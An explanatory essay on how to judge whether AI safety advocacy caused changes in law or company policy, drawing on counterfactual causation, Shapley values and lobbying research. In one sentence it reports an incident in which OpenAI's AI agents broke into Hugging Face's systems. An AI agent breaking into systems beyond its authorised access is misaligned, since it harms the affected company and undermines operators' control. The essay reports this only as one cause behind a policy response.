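# How to judge whether AI safety efforts caused a change in law or company policy

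## What the question is and why it is hard to answer

AI safety efforts are attempts to make governments and companies guard against serious harm from advanced AI, such as large cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and systems that their operators can no longer control. The people involved include researchers, charities, campaign groups, civil servants and employees of AI companies. Since 2018, companies have dropped contracts and published safety policies, governments have signed declarations, and several American states have passed laws on the most capable models, known as frontier models. Some people have credited safety efforts with many of these changes, while others have argued that the changes would have happened anyway.

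Judging whether AI safety efforts caused a change in law or company policy is a problem of causal attribution, which means working out how much one cause contributed to an outcome that also had other causes. Historians and political scientists have long faced this problem. AI policy is a hard case because the changes are few and recent, and much of the work behind them happened in private.

### Inside work, outside pressure and other causes

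Inside work is an attempt to change a decision from within an institution or through trusted private access to it, such as by advising an official, drafting text or taking a job at an AI company. Charbel-Raphael (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, gives an example from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which he co-founded. A UNESCO working group was drafting a report on "red lines" for AI, and the draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, and the working group added it to the draft.

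Outside pressure is an attempt to change a decision through the press, open letters, protest, campaigns or public opinion. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) explains from his own work at the British campaign group ControlAI that it buys advertisements aimed at ordinary people.

Other causes, such as commercial interest, a politician's own aims, an incident or a new AI product, could have produced the change without AI safety efforts. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that he was "seemingly" reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. If so, the models' new abilities may have been reason enough without any campaign, though someone presumably had to explain them to the president.

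In practice, insiders and outsiders use each other's methods. ControlAI, which almost everyone counts as an outsider, buys advertisements, but it also sends cold emails to politicians and briefs them, which is close to inside work. Alfour reports that in little more than a year the group briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, of whom 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. Company employees, who are insiders, have also used an outsider's method. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in 2026 that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown in AI development.

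SB 1047, a California safety bill that failed in 2024, shows how inside and outside influence can mix in a single case. The blog Astral Codex Ten cites a New York Times account in which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers and entrepreneurs mingled with activists. The blog adds that much of the detail came from the bill's three co-sponsoring organisations, including Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group now called Encode. Yet the careers site 80,000 Hours describes Encode's founder as trying to influence AI policy "from the outside". Encode did both kinds of work, so it is safer to classify acts than people or organisations. Charbel-Raphael also cautions that the distinction between inside and outside often matches the one between private and public, or between ministries and parliaments, but that none of these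 distinctions always matches the others.

Safety work can contribute to a change even when the change seems to have other causes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, tied the company's new safeguards and slower pace to two developments. The first was a security incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The incident and the new capability are both causes other than safety work, but OpenAI employees had written the framework years earlier, and without it the evidence about Astra might not have prompted any particular response.

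### Three kinds of change

A company commitment is a decision by executives, sometimes with their board, and the same people can usually reverse it. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and took the pledge off its website in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Company decisions like these leave a patchy record of published policies, staff memos, leaks and press reports. Sometimes a government brings companies together and announces what they agreed to, as in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies still decide, but there is then an official text and a list of some of the meetings that preceded it.

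Legislation involves more decision-makers and leaves the fullest record. Legislators vote on a bill, and a governor or president signs or vetoes it. Researchers can usually find successive drafts, amendments, recorded votes and the names of a bill's sponsors, and often disclosures of who paid lobbyists. They can also read what the law requires. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains that SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, requires major developers to publish frameworks setting out how they will test for catastrophic risks, protect against them and respond to dangerous incidents. The record tends to lack the conversations before the first draft and any reasons the governor had for signing but did not state.

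A summit declaration is a text endorsed jointly by ministers or heads of government. The host picks the subject and the guests, and officials from the attending countries negotiate the wording. The public then gets the final text, a list of participants and official statements, while drafts and negotiating notes mostly stay in ministries. Because every government has to accept every sentence, one reluctant delegation can matter more than dozens of enthusiastic ones, and its objections are likely to be missing from the public record.

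The main cases in dispute run from 2018 to 2026:

| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google decides not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract | Company |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | Company, through government |
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration | Summit |
| May 2024 | OpenAI frees most former staff from non-disparagement agreements | Company |
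| May 2025 | OpenAI says its nonprofit will keep control of the business | Company |
| 2025–2026 | California, New York and Illinois adopt frontier AI laws | Legislation |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI pauses parts of its model training | Company |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Company, through government |

Some of these events happened in stages that a single date leaves out. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause. Another pause followed in September, and training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, as *Trump’s AI Accord*, from the legal publisher Mondaq, points out. Its signatories did not agree on dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees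 until December, at a meeting described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Who needs the answer

Funders most directly need to judge whether an effort caused a change, because they decide which efforts to support. If they misread the record, they may fund the group with the best press release and neglect the one that wrote the memo an official used. They can just as easily give too much credit to private influence, which is hard to check. A group with very little of it can claim a great deal, and a clumsy adviser can turn an official against the whole subject without anyone outside the meeting finding out.

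People choosing careers also rely on judgements about which efforts changed law or company policy, and they may act on them for years. Charbel-Raphael thinks the AI safety community undervalues private work in ministries and international bodies. Someone who believes him may spend ten years doing that work, while someone moved by Encode's story may spend ten years on campaigns. Each would be relying on an account of what has worked, which could be wrong.

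Campaigners risk copying a tactic after the conditions it depended on have gone. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven in 2018, and Google backed down. In 2026, close to 600 signed a letter against a new Pentagon deal, later rising to about a thousand by one employee's estimate, but Google went ahead. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and tighter control of internal communication had weakened them. She also noted that rival companies had by then accepted similar terms. If the 2018 petition did work, it may have been because Google's managers feared losing engineers they could not replace. In that case, campaigners who tried to match its number of signatures would be copying the wrong thing.

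Historians have no deadline, but their errors last, and later movements learn from what they write. An effort can also do harm, which people will miss if they ask only whether it helped.

### Why clean evidence is scarce

Historians of AI policy have only a handful of events to study, each unlike the others. Nobody can hold the Bletchley summit again without the open letters of spring 2023, or with a different prime minister, and compare the two declarations. A medical trial can make this kind of comparison, separating a drug's effect from luck by treating many patients and leaving others untreated.

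Much of what happened at and before those events was private. Charbel-Raphael estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, consisting of memos and letters to a single policymaker, and he guesses that perhaps 90% of the policy work done inside administrations is largely invisible too. He lists fourteen questions about recent AI governance, including who convinced the British prime minister Rishi Sunak of AI risks and who negotiated the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. He writes that CeSIA took part in some of these events, but that he does not really know the answers to many of the questions.

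Charbel-Raphael is nevertheless sure that it all happened by "sheer force of will", but the list is not enough evidence for that. Asking who persuaded Sunak assumes that somebody did, when he may have made up his own mind after reading the news. Even if we can name the person who persuaded him, we may not know whether someone else would have done so a month later. Charbel-Raphael does accept part of a colleague's objection that outside pressure may have created the conditions in which insiders could act.

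Many efforts to influence a policy also run at once. In the White House's account of the three months before the July 2023 commitments, the president and vice president met the heads of four AI companies in May, the president met experts and researchers in San Francisco in June, and the vice president met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. Officials also held a cybersecurity meeting at the companies' request and consulted twenty other governments. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders before the Bletchley summit, so any of them could truthfully say that the government had consulted them.

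Most people who describe how a policy came about have a stake in the story. For example, while SB 53 awaited signature, Senator Wiener's office issued a press release in which Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media gave "great credit" to Wiener and to a working group set up by the governor. When the governor signed the bill, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it a landmark moment for the AI safety movement (Kleinman 2025, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*). 80,000 Hours says Encode helped to pass the law. All of these accounts could be true at once, so they help little in dividing up the credit.

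Failures mostly go unrecorded. ControlAI can announce 112 supportive lawmakers, but a group that had briefed just as many and persuaded none would have little reason to publish the number. A memo that an official deletes unread leaves no record. SB 1047 is unusual because it failed publicly enough for people to write about it at length. This causes selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that were picked because they succeeded, were visible or left records. The eight cases in the table have the same bias, since each is a change that happened.

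### The sceptic's view

Safety organisations saw the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as their opportunity and spent two years trying to use it. At the end of 2024, the policy researcher Anton Leicht wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) that it was far from obvious that this work had made comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028 much more likely. Awareness had risen, but he expected moderately serious harms from AI to raise it anyway, and the advocates now had organised, well-funded opponents. He thought the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, were a large exception and a real success.

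Later events partly support Leicht's argument. Harms of roughly the kind he predicted occurred in 2026, and OpenAI named one of them as a reason for slowing down, which fits his argument. But those harms cannot explain SB 53, which California's governor signed in 2025. Leicht could reasonably reply that SB 53, which is built around publishing safety frameworks, falls short of the comprehensive legislation he had in mind.

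The same doubt applies to companies. A firm that sells AI models has commercial reasons to test them and find out why they misbehave, because customers avoid products they cannot rely on. It would presumably do some of this even if no safety movement existed. Films had also made the idea of a machine turning on its makers familiar decades before most of today's AI safety organisations opened.

However, the claim that a change would have happened anyway needs the same sort of evidence as the claim that a campaign caused it. Both depend on what would have happened without the campaign, which nobody observed. Evidence that the change would have happened anyway could be a plan that predates the campaign, or a similar company that acted without pressure. This explanation is also more believable for some parts of a change than for others. With ChatGPT in the news, some government would very likely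 have called a meeting about AI in 2023. It is much less clear that 28 countries, including China and the United States, would have agreed to refer to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, a phrase that appears in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

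## Stating the change and the counterfactual precisely

"The campaign got the law passed" can mean that the law would not exist without the campaign, that it passed sooner because of the campaign, or that it contains a duty it would otherwise have lacked. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false, so the first step in judging any case is to write down exactly what changed.

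### Five aspects of a change

An effort can affect whether someone adopts a measure, when they adopt it, what it covers, how strict it is and whether anyone carries it out. Coverage and strictness are easy to confuse. A law may cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but still not be very strict, because it only requires companies to publish a plan.

Many efforts affect one aspect of a change and hardly affect the others. The UNESCO working group would presumably have finished its report on red lines without CeSIA, so CeSIA's claim is about the report's content. Anyone who persuaded the six companies to sign the White House Accord, which carries no penalties, can claim credit for its adoption but very little for its strictness. If the companies then hire auditors, other people may turn out to be responsible. Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years, so the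 people who won it can claim credit only for those years.

An effort can also help one aspect and harm another. Suppose campaigners insist that a bill should make companies report safety incidents. As a result, the chance that the bill includes this duty, if it passes, rises from 0.4 to 0.7. But their insistence also makes enemies, which lowers the bill's chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.45. Incident reporting is now more likely to become law (0.315, up from 0.24), but the rest of the bill is less likely to. Whether the campaigners did well depends on how much the rest of the bill was worth.

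### What "without the effort" means

The counterfactual needs the same care. The usual rule for constructing it comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory defines causes by what would have happened without them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes it, the past stays as it was until just before the event, the event is removed, and things run on from there.

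The rule prevents a common mistake. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably helped to prompt the open letters of spring 2023, and it probably alarmed some ministers directly. Without the letters, ChatGPT would still have been released, and any ministers who had already tried it would still have done so. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the absence of the letters alone that there would have been less worry about AI, and so no Bletchley summit.

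The counterfactual has to account for how other people would have acted without the safety effort, including anyone who would have made the same case a little later. This applies to opponents too, since some of the organised opposition that Leicht described would not have existed if safety advocates had done nothing.

### Contribution to probability, timing and content

An effort's contribution is the difference between what happened, or was likely to happen, with the effort and what would have happened without it. For the three main kinds of claim the formulas are:

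- Probability: P(change by a given date, with the effort) − P(change by that date, without it)
- Timing: expected date without the effort − expected date with it
- Content: P(provision in the final text, with the effort) − P(provision in the final text, without it)

The content formula applies to one provision at a time and assumes that some text emerges in both cases. Strictness and implementation work the same way, except that a measure such as the size of a fine or the share of companies that comply replaces the provision.

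The first formula does not require proof that the change was impossible without the effort. Lewis allowed for causes that only raise the chance of their effects. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone has wired a bomb to a Geiger counter, and a dial sets how likely the bomb is to go off. If you turn up the dial and the bomb explodes, you helped cause the explosion, even though it might have gone off at the lower setting.

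People can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a campaign caused a law, often because they have different dates in mind. Suppose a state's frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 because of a campaign, and that without the campaign a slower bill would have brought in the same law on 1 July 2028. The campaign brought the law forward by 18 months. Its effect on the probability of having the law depends on the date chosen. It raised the probability that the law would be in force on 1 January 2028 from 0 to 100%, but didn't change the probability that it would be in force on 1 January 2030.

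The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described a similar case. Rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay, but few would say that it caused the fire. Likewise, the campaigners in the example can claim credit for the 18 months but not for the law. That may still be a large effect. If the law prevents one serious incident every three years, having it for 18 more months prevents half an incident on average.

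Real cases are less certain. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the law would have come 18 months later, a 30% chance that it would have come three years later, and a 20% chance that it would not have come within ten years. If we count the last case as a ten-year delay, the expected gain from the efforts is 0.5 × 18 + 0.3 × 36 + 0.2 × 120, or about 44 months. More than half of that comes from the 20% chance of no law within ten years, which is also the hardest of the three to estimate.

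### Why two honest claims can add up to too much

Most changes have had more than one effort behind them. Take an invented law whose chance of passing depends on who is working for it:

| Efforts made | Chance that the law passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Inside work only | 0.3 |
| Outside pressure only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.6 |

Both efforts took place, so the chance was 0.6. Without the inside work it would have been 0.2, so the insiders can correctly say they added 0.4. Without the outside pressure it would have been 0.3, so the campaigners can correctly say they added 0.3. These claims add up to 0.7, but the two efforts together raised the chance by only 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6.

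The extra 0.2 arises because the efforts help each other. Inside work alone adds 0.2 and outside pressure alone adds 0.1, which makes 0.3. The remaining 0.2 of the gain appears only when both are present, so each side counts all of it.

Epidemiologists often meet this problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that the shares of a disease that would disappear without each exposure can add up to more than 100%. *The causal pie model* repeats the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. The lamp goes dark if any one of them is missing, so each is 100% responsible for the light, and the shares add up to 500%. Each figure is correct, but adding them up is a mistake, and a funder might make the same mistake by adding up the credit claimed in five charities' annual reports.

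Once the law has passed, people usually want to know how likely it is that it would have failed without a given effort. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), call this the probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. If an effort never causes the law to fail when it would otherwise have passed, this probability equals the effort's contribution to the chance of passage divided by the chance of passage with the effort. For the inside work that is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. For the outside pressure it is 0.3 / 0.6, or one half.

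Courts have used a version of this. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a federal court in California that required plaintiffs suing over silicone breast implants to show a "doubling of the risk". The probability of necessity reaches one half when the risk doubles. In the invented case, the outside pressure would just meet this standard because it exactly doubled the law's chances, and the inside work would exceed it because it tripled them.

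The assumption that the effort never does harm is a strong one in politics. If the inside work could also have sunk a bill that would otherwise have passed, two thirds is the lowest figure consistent with the two probabilities, because any cases where the work sank the law must be offset by additional cases where it saved the law.

### The Shapley split

A standard way to divide the gain among the parties is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

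Two parties can arrive in two orders. If the insiders arrive first, they raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.3, adding 0.2, and the campaigners then raise it to 0.6, adding 0.3. If the campaigners arrive first, they add 0.1 and the insiders then add 0.4. The insiders' average is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3, and the campaigners' average is (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. These shares add up to 0.5, the total gain from 0.1 to 0.6. Each side is credited with what it would have added alone, plus half of the 0.2 that required both.

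The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, a party that never makes any difference gets nothing, and a party's share in two projects taken together equals the sum of its shares in each. These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but they are a choice, so the evidence cannot show that the insiders "really" caused 0.3 of the law.

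The method also needs a probability for every combination of parties, including combinations that never occurred. Two parties need four probabilities, three need eight and ten need 1,024. The answer also changes with how one counts the parties, even if everyone's actions stay the same. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of an Indian state that runs a vaccination programme while a charity sends people reminders. If the state counts as one body, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000. In the case of the invented law, if the outside pressure came from two groups, each useless without the other, the campaigners' combined share rises from 0.2 to about 0.23.

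Sempere argues that people should choose projects by their Shapley value. Suppose two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If each donor claims all 15 units because the joint project would fail without them, both choose it, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Under Shapley values, each donor gets credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so both choose the separate projects.

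But the Shapley value can also mislead. Suppose another donor is certain to pay for a project worth 30, and either donor could pay for it alone. A donor who joins in gets a Shapley share of 15 but changes nothing, while a neglected project worth 10 that they could have funded instead goes unfunded. Someone deciding what to do next should ask what their own effort would change, given what others will do. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit afterwards, such as when a funder compares several grantees.

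### When either effort was enough, and when neither was

Honest claims can also add up to too little when a change is overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Removing any one would have made no difference. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently at about the same time. Without either man, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so each man's individual contribution to whether it exists is zero.

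The opposite case is an effort that works only because another opened the way. Here are both cases beside the original one. All three begin at 0.1 with no effort and end at 0.6 with both:

| Case | Inside only | Outside only | Insiders' claim | Campaigners' claim | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts reinforce each other | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Either effort is enough | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
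| Neither works alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

An observer who knows only that both efforts took place and the law passed cannot tell these cases apart. The Shapley shares are the same in the last two cases, even though in one a funder could have dropped either effort without loss, and in the other dropping either would have lost the whole gain. Anyone who reports Shapley shares should also report the separate claims.

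When one effort allows another to succeed, observers tend to credit whichever came last. If the Indian state builds clinics that stand empty until the charity sends reminders, the charity seems to deserve all the credit, but if the charity was ready first and had to wait for the clinics, the state seems to deserve it. The same happens with policy changes, where it usually favours insiders because their memos and meetings come shortly before the decision.

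The order also matters if the first effort produced the second. Suppose that, in the original example, the adviser got a meeting only because press coverage had worried the minister. Removing the outside pressure then removes the inside work too, so the law's chance falls to 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the campaigners can now claim 0.5. The insiders can still claim 0.4, because the press coverage would have happened without them.

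### The "but for" test and its critics

Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have happened "but for" some act. The contributions above are a graded version of this test. Philosophers have long known that the test gives strange results, for reasons that include overdetermination.

The counterfactual test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before a second that would have had the same effect. In an example from Lewis, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds fire. The dictator would have died even without the first shot, so the test wrongly implies that the first assassin did not cause his death. The same problem can arise in policy when an adviser persuades a minister a week before a colleague was due to try.

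Lewis replied by following the chain of events. The death depended on the bullet in the air, because by then the second assassin had given up, and the bullet depended on the first assassin. But this fails if the backup never gives up. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Even if her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have broken the bottle, so no chain of dependence connects her throw to the bottle breaking.

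In 2000 Lewis proposed a broader account, in which one event causes another if changing the first would change whether, when or how the second happens. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier or used a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken differently, while small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Critics objected that this counts too many things as causes, including Bennett's December rain. The same problem arises in policy, where a delegate who has one comma moved influences how a declaration comes out without causing it to exist. Stating at the start whether the claim is about a policy's existence, timing or content removes most of the difficulty.

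The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different route in *Causes and Explanations*. They represent a case as a set of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others, and apply the but-for test while holding some of the other variables fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the rule by allowing variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause, but no choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause.

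A careful historian would treat two memos on the same subject in a similar way. If the minister read the first and left the second unopened, the historian asks what would have happened without the first, assuming the second stayed unopened. The answer shows which memo produced the decision, but not that the decision depended on it, since the minister might have opened the second memo the next day.

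Overdetermined cases remain awkward. Lewis thought that people had no clear judgements about them and that they were a poor test of any theory. On Halpern's 2015 definition, if lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to burn down a forest, the two together caused the fire and each was only part of the cause. If the fire needed both, each was a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. A voter for the winner of a 6–5 election has a responsibility of 1 for the result. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides first, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Similarly, a legislator who cast the deciding vote for a bill can claim more responsibility for it than one of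 forty who passed a bill by a wide margin.

None of these accounts has settled the debate. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) sets out twelve formal definitions of causation, one of them equivalent to Halpern's latest. The verdicts also depend on the model. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that A can cause B in one reasonable model and not in another, and considers this an advantage because it makes people argue about which model fits the world. For AI policy, that mostly means arguing about whether there was a second adviser and what that adviser would have done.

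It is best to separate whether an effort produced a change from how much it raised the probability of that change. An effort may have produced a change yet added almost nothing to its probability, because someone else was about to do the same thing. A historian may care more about the first finding and a funder about the second.

### A template for any case

1. The change: on [date], [people or body] adopted, dropped or altered [measure], in [document].
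2. The aspect in dispute: adoption, timing, content, strictness or implementation. Fill in a separate form for each.
3. The effort: between [date] and [date], [people] did [acts]. Mark each act as inside work or outside pressure.
4. The counterfactual: with everything before [date] unchanged and this effort absent, [body] would have done [what] by [date]. Name anyone who would have stepped in, and any opponents who would have stayed quiet.
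5. The chances by [date]: with no effort __, inside work only __, outside pressure only __, both __. Give ranges, and widen them for combinations that never occurred.
6. The contribution: __ in probability, __ months, or __ in the chance of [provision].
7. How the efforts combined: they reinforced each other, either was enough, neither worked alone, or one made the other possible.
8. The route: [evidence] shows that the change did or did not come about through this effort.

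## How often lobbying and advocacy change policy at all

To estimate a law's chances without a campaign, it helps to know how often similar proposals become law and how much similar campaigns have helped them. Political scientists have measured these base rates mainly in Washington, on subjects such as trade, medicine and energy. Most of the proposals they followed failed, and money was a poor predictor of success.

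### Most lobbied issues stay as they were

The best evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008). Most earlier work had looked at famous policy fights, so the team built a random sample of issues. They drew organisations from the disclosure reports that American lobbying organisations must file, with the chance of selection proportional to each organisation's activity. They then asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had most recently dealt with. The 98 resulting issues ranged from trade relations with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. Leech, who worked on the study, and Pfaff describe it as the only one of its kind to use randomly selected issues.

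Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on six in ten after four. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot, with significant changes outnumbering modest ones by more than two to one after four years. Lobbying lasted at least six years on sixty-two of the issues, so a campaign judged after two years will often still be under way.

The book's summary on Chicago Reference says that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. This is misleading because the four-year figure is a share of issues, not campaigns. On most of the issues where policy stayed the same, some lobbyists were trying to prevent change, and they succeeded.

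Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources were a poor predictor of which side won. On several measures, the side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. One reason is that a strong push for change brings out strong opponents. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance of resources. Policy changed on five of the 12 where supporters of change had the advantage, and on one of the seven where defenders of existing policy had it.

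In a statistical model that controlled for other factors, having more resources than one's opponents had a modest effect on success. A side seeking change had a 0.17 chance of winning some change within two years if its relative resources were at the 20th percentile, and a 0.32 chance at the 80th. For a side defending existing policy, the chance of success rose from 0.76 to 0.94 between the same percentiles. After four years, the effect of resources was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

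The president's administration mattered far more. Defenders of existing policy had a 0.88 chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 0.29 chance when it was. About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials, and very few of the officials involved were neutral. This makes it harder to show that inside work persuaded an official, who may have wanted the measure all along.

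The study's main weakness is that it recorded who got what they wanted, but not what would have happened otherwise. An administration may back changes that were already likely, or back them because advocates persuaded it. The sample also favored issues that involved Congress, so it probably missed many disputes in courts and agencies.

### What lobbying adds to a proposal's chances

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, the economist Karam Kang (2015) tried to measure the effect of lobbying directly. She followed every energy policy that members of Congress introduced in 2007 and 2008 outside spending bills. She counted policies instead of bills because Congress often drops a provision from one bill and puts it in another. Of the 538 policies, 45 (8.4%) became law, and more than 70% never reached the floor of either chamber.

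The success rate depends heavily on whether one counts policies or bills. The 538 policies appeared in 445 bills, of which only five passed. A tax credit for solar power, for example, was in an energy bill that failed, but the credit later became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Counting bills would give a success rate of about 1% and record the solar campaign as a failure. Someone judging SB 1047 could make the same mistake if parts of it reappeared in later laws.

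Kang estimated that lobbying by four energy industry coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, renewables) changed a policy's chance of passing by an average of 0.05 percentage points. Firms disclose their total lobbying spending but not what they spend on each policy, so she based the estimate on total spending, the record of what passed, and an assumption that each coalition spent on a policy until an extra dollar would bring back only a dollar in expected benefit. A coalition with no rivals would have had to spend $3 million or more to gain 1.2 points, and rivals cancelled about a fifth of the direct effect. Lobbying still paid, because the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition.

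These figures depend on the assumption that companies' lobbying spending reflects what they expect from a particular policy. Spending is a weaker guide to those expectations if companies lobby partly to stay on good terms with legislators. Kang also left environmental groups out of the model.

Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated a much larger effect in their study of the Waxman–Markey bill, a failed American plan to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. According to a summary by emLab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, they estimated that lobbying by both sides together cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. The chance fell from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to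 gain.

The two results are compatible. Most of Kang's policies died in committee, and lobbying can do little for a proposal that Congress was never going to consider. Waxman–Markey was closely contested, with a great deal of money at stake. Anyone judging whether an effort changed policy should therefore look for a base rate among proposals that got about as far as the one in question.

### Whether policy follows public opinion

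Much outside pressure works by changing public opinion, so the starting estimate of how often it succeeds depends partly on whether governments do what the public wants. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared the wishes of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups with what the government did on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002 (the count is from The Journalist's Resource). They found that economic elites and business groups had a substantial effect, while average citizens and mass-membership groups had "little or no independent influence" (quoted in Bashir's 2015 critique).

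The word "independent" matters because average and affluent people sometimes want the same thing and get it. Their influence then has to be separated statistically, and this model's estimates assigned it to the affluent. Peter Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, points out that even where the two groups disagreed, policy change in Gilens's data matched the wishes of average Americans almost as often as those of the affluent. Bashir used a simulation to question the method, and Gilens and Page published a reply. The debate continues, and *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026) contends that a choice of method has misled research on whether policy responds to public opinion.

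Public opinion may therefore affect policy, but a favourable poll is not evidence that a campaign worked. The data also cover only issues that pollsters asked about, which excludes most of the technical detail in a typical AI bill.

### Comments on proposed rules

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version, which leaves an unusually full record of who asked for what. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this process. Early studies found little sign that business had a special advantage. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, including a 2006 paper with Jason Webb Yackee, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence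 on final rules.

Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 is a reason to lower expectations about how often public comments change policy. Tran and colleagues report that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Being cited in the explanation of a final rule is therefore weak evidence that a group influenced it.

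Love's figure covers only comments that agencies chose to cite, and some of the changes would have happened anyway, so it doesn't mean that comments succeed a third of the time.

Mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send the same letter, do worse. Research that Tran and colleagues cite found that they have little measurable influence on final rules. This can be consistent with the finding that numbers matter, because an agency may respond to fifty organisations with separate arguments but not to fifty thousand copies of one argument. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

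### Comments on AI policy

For AI, researchers can so far describe what people submitted to the government much better than what those submissions achieved. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources each comment cited because companies might overwhelm regulators with technical material. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses.

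If regulators value evidence as much as the former officials said, this should help groups outside industry. The study cannot show whether it did, because many of the proposals have not led to a regulation and so had no outcome to measure. The researchers also included only requests that had produced a government response, such as a report or guidance, and excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. Kevin Wei and co-authors have instead used interviews to study companies' influence on AI policy.

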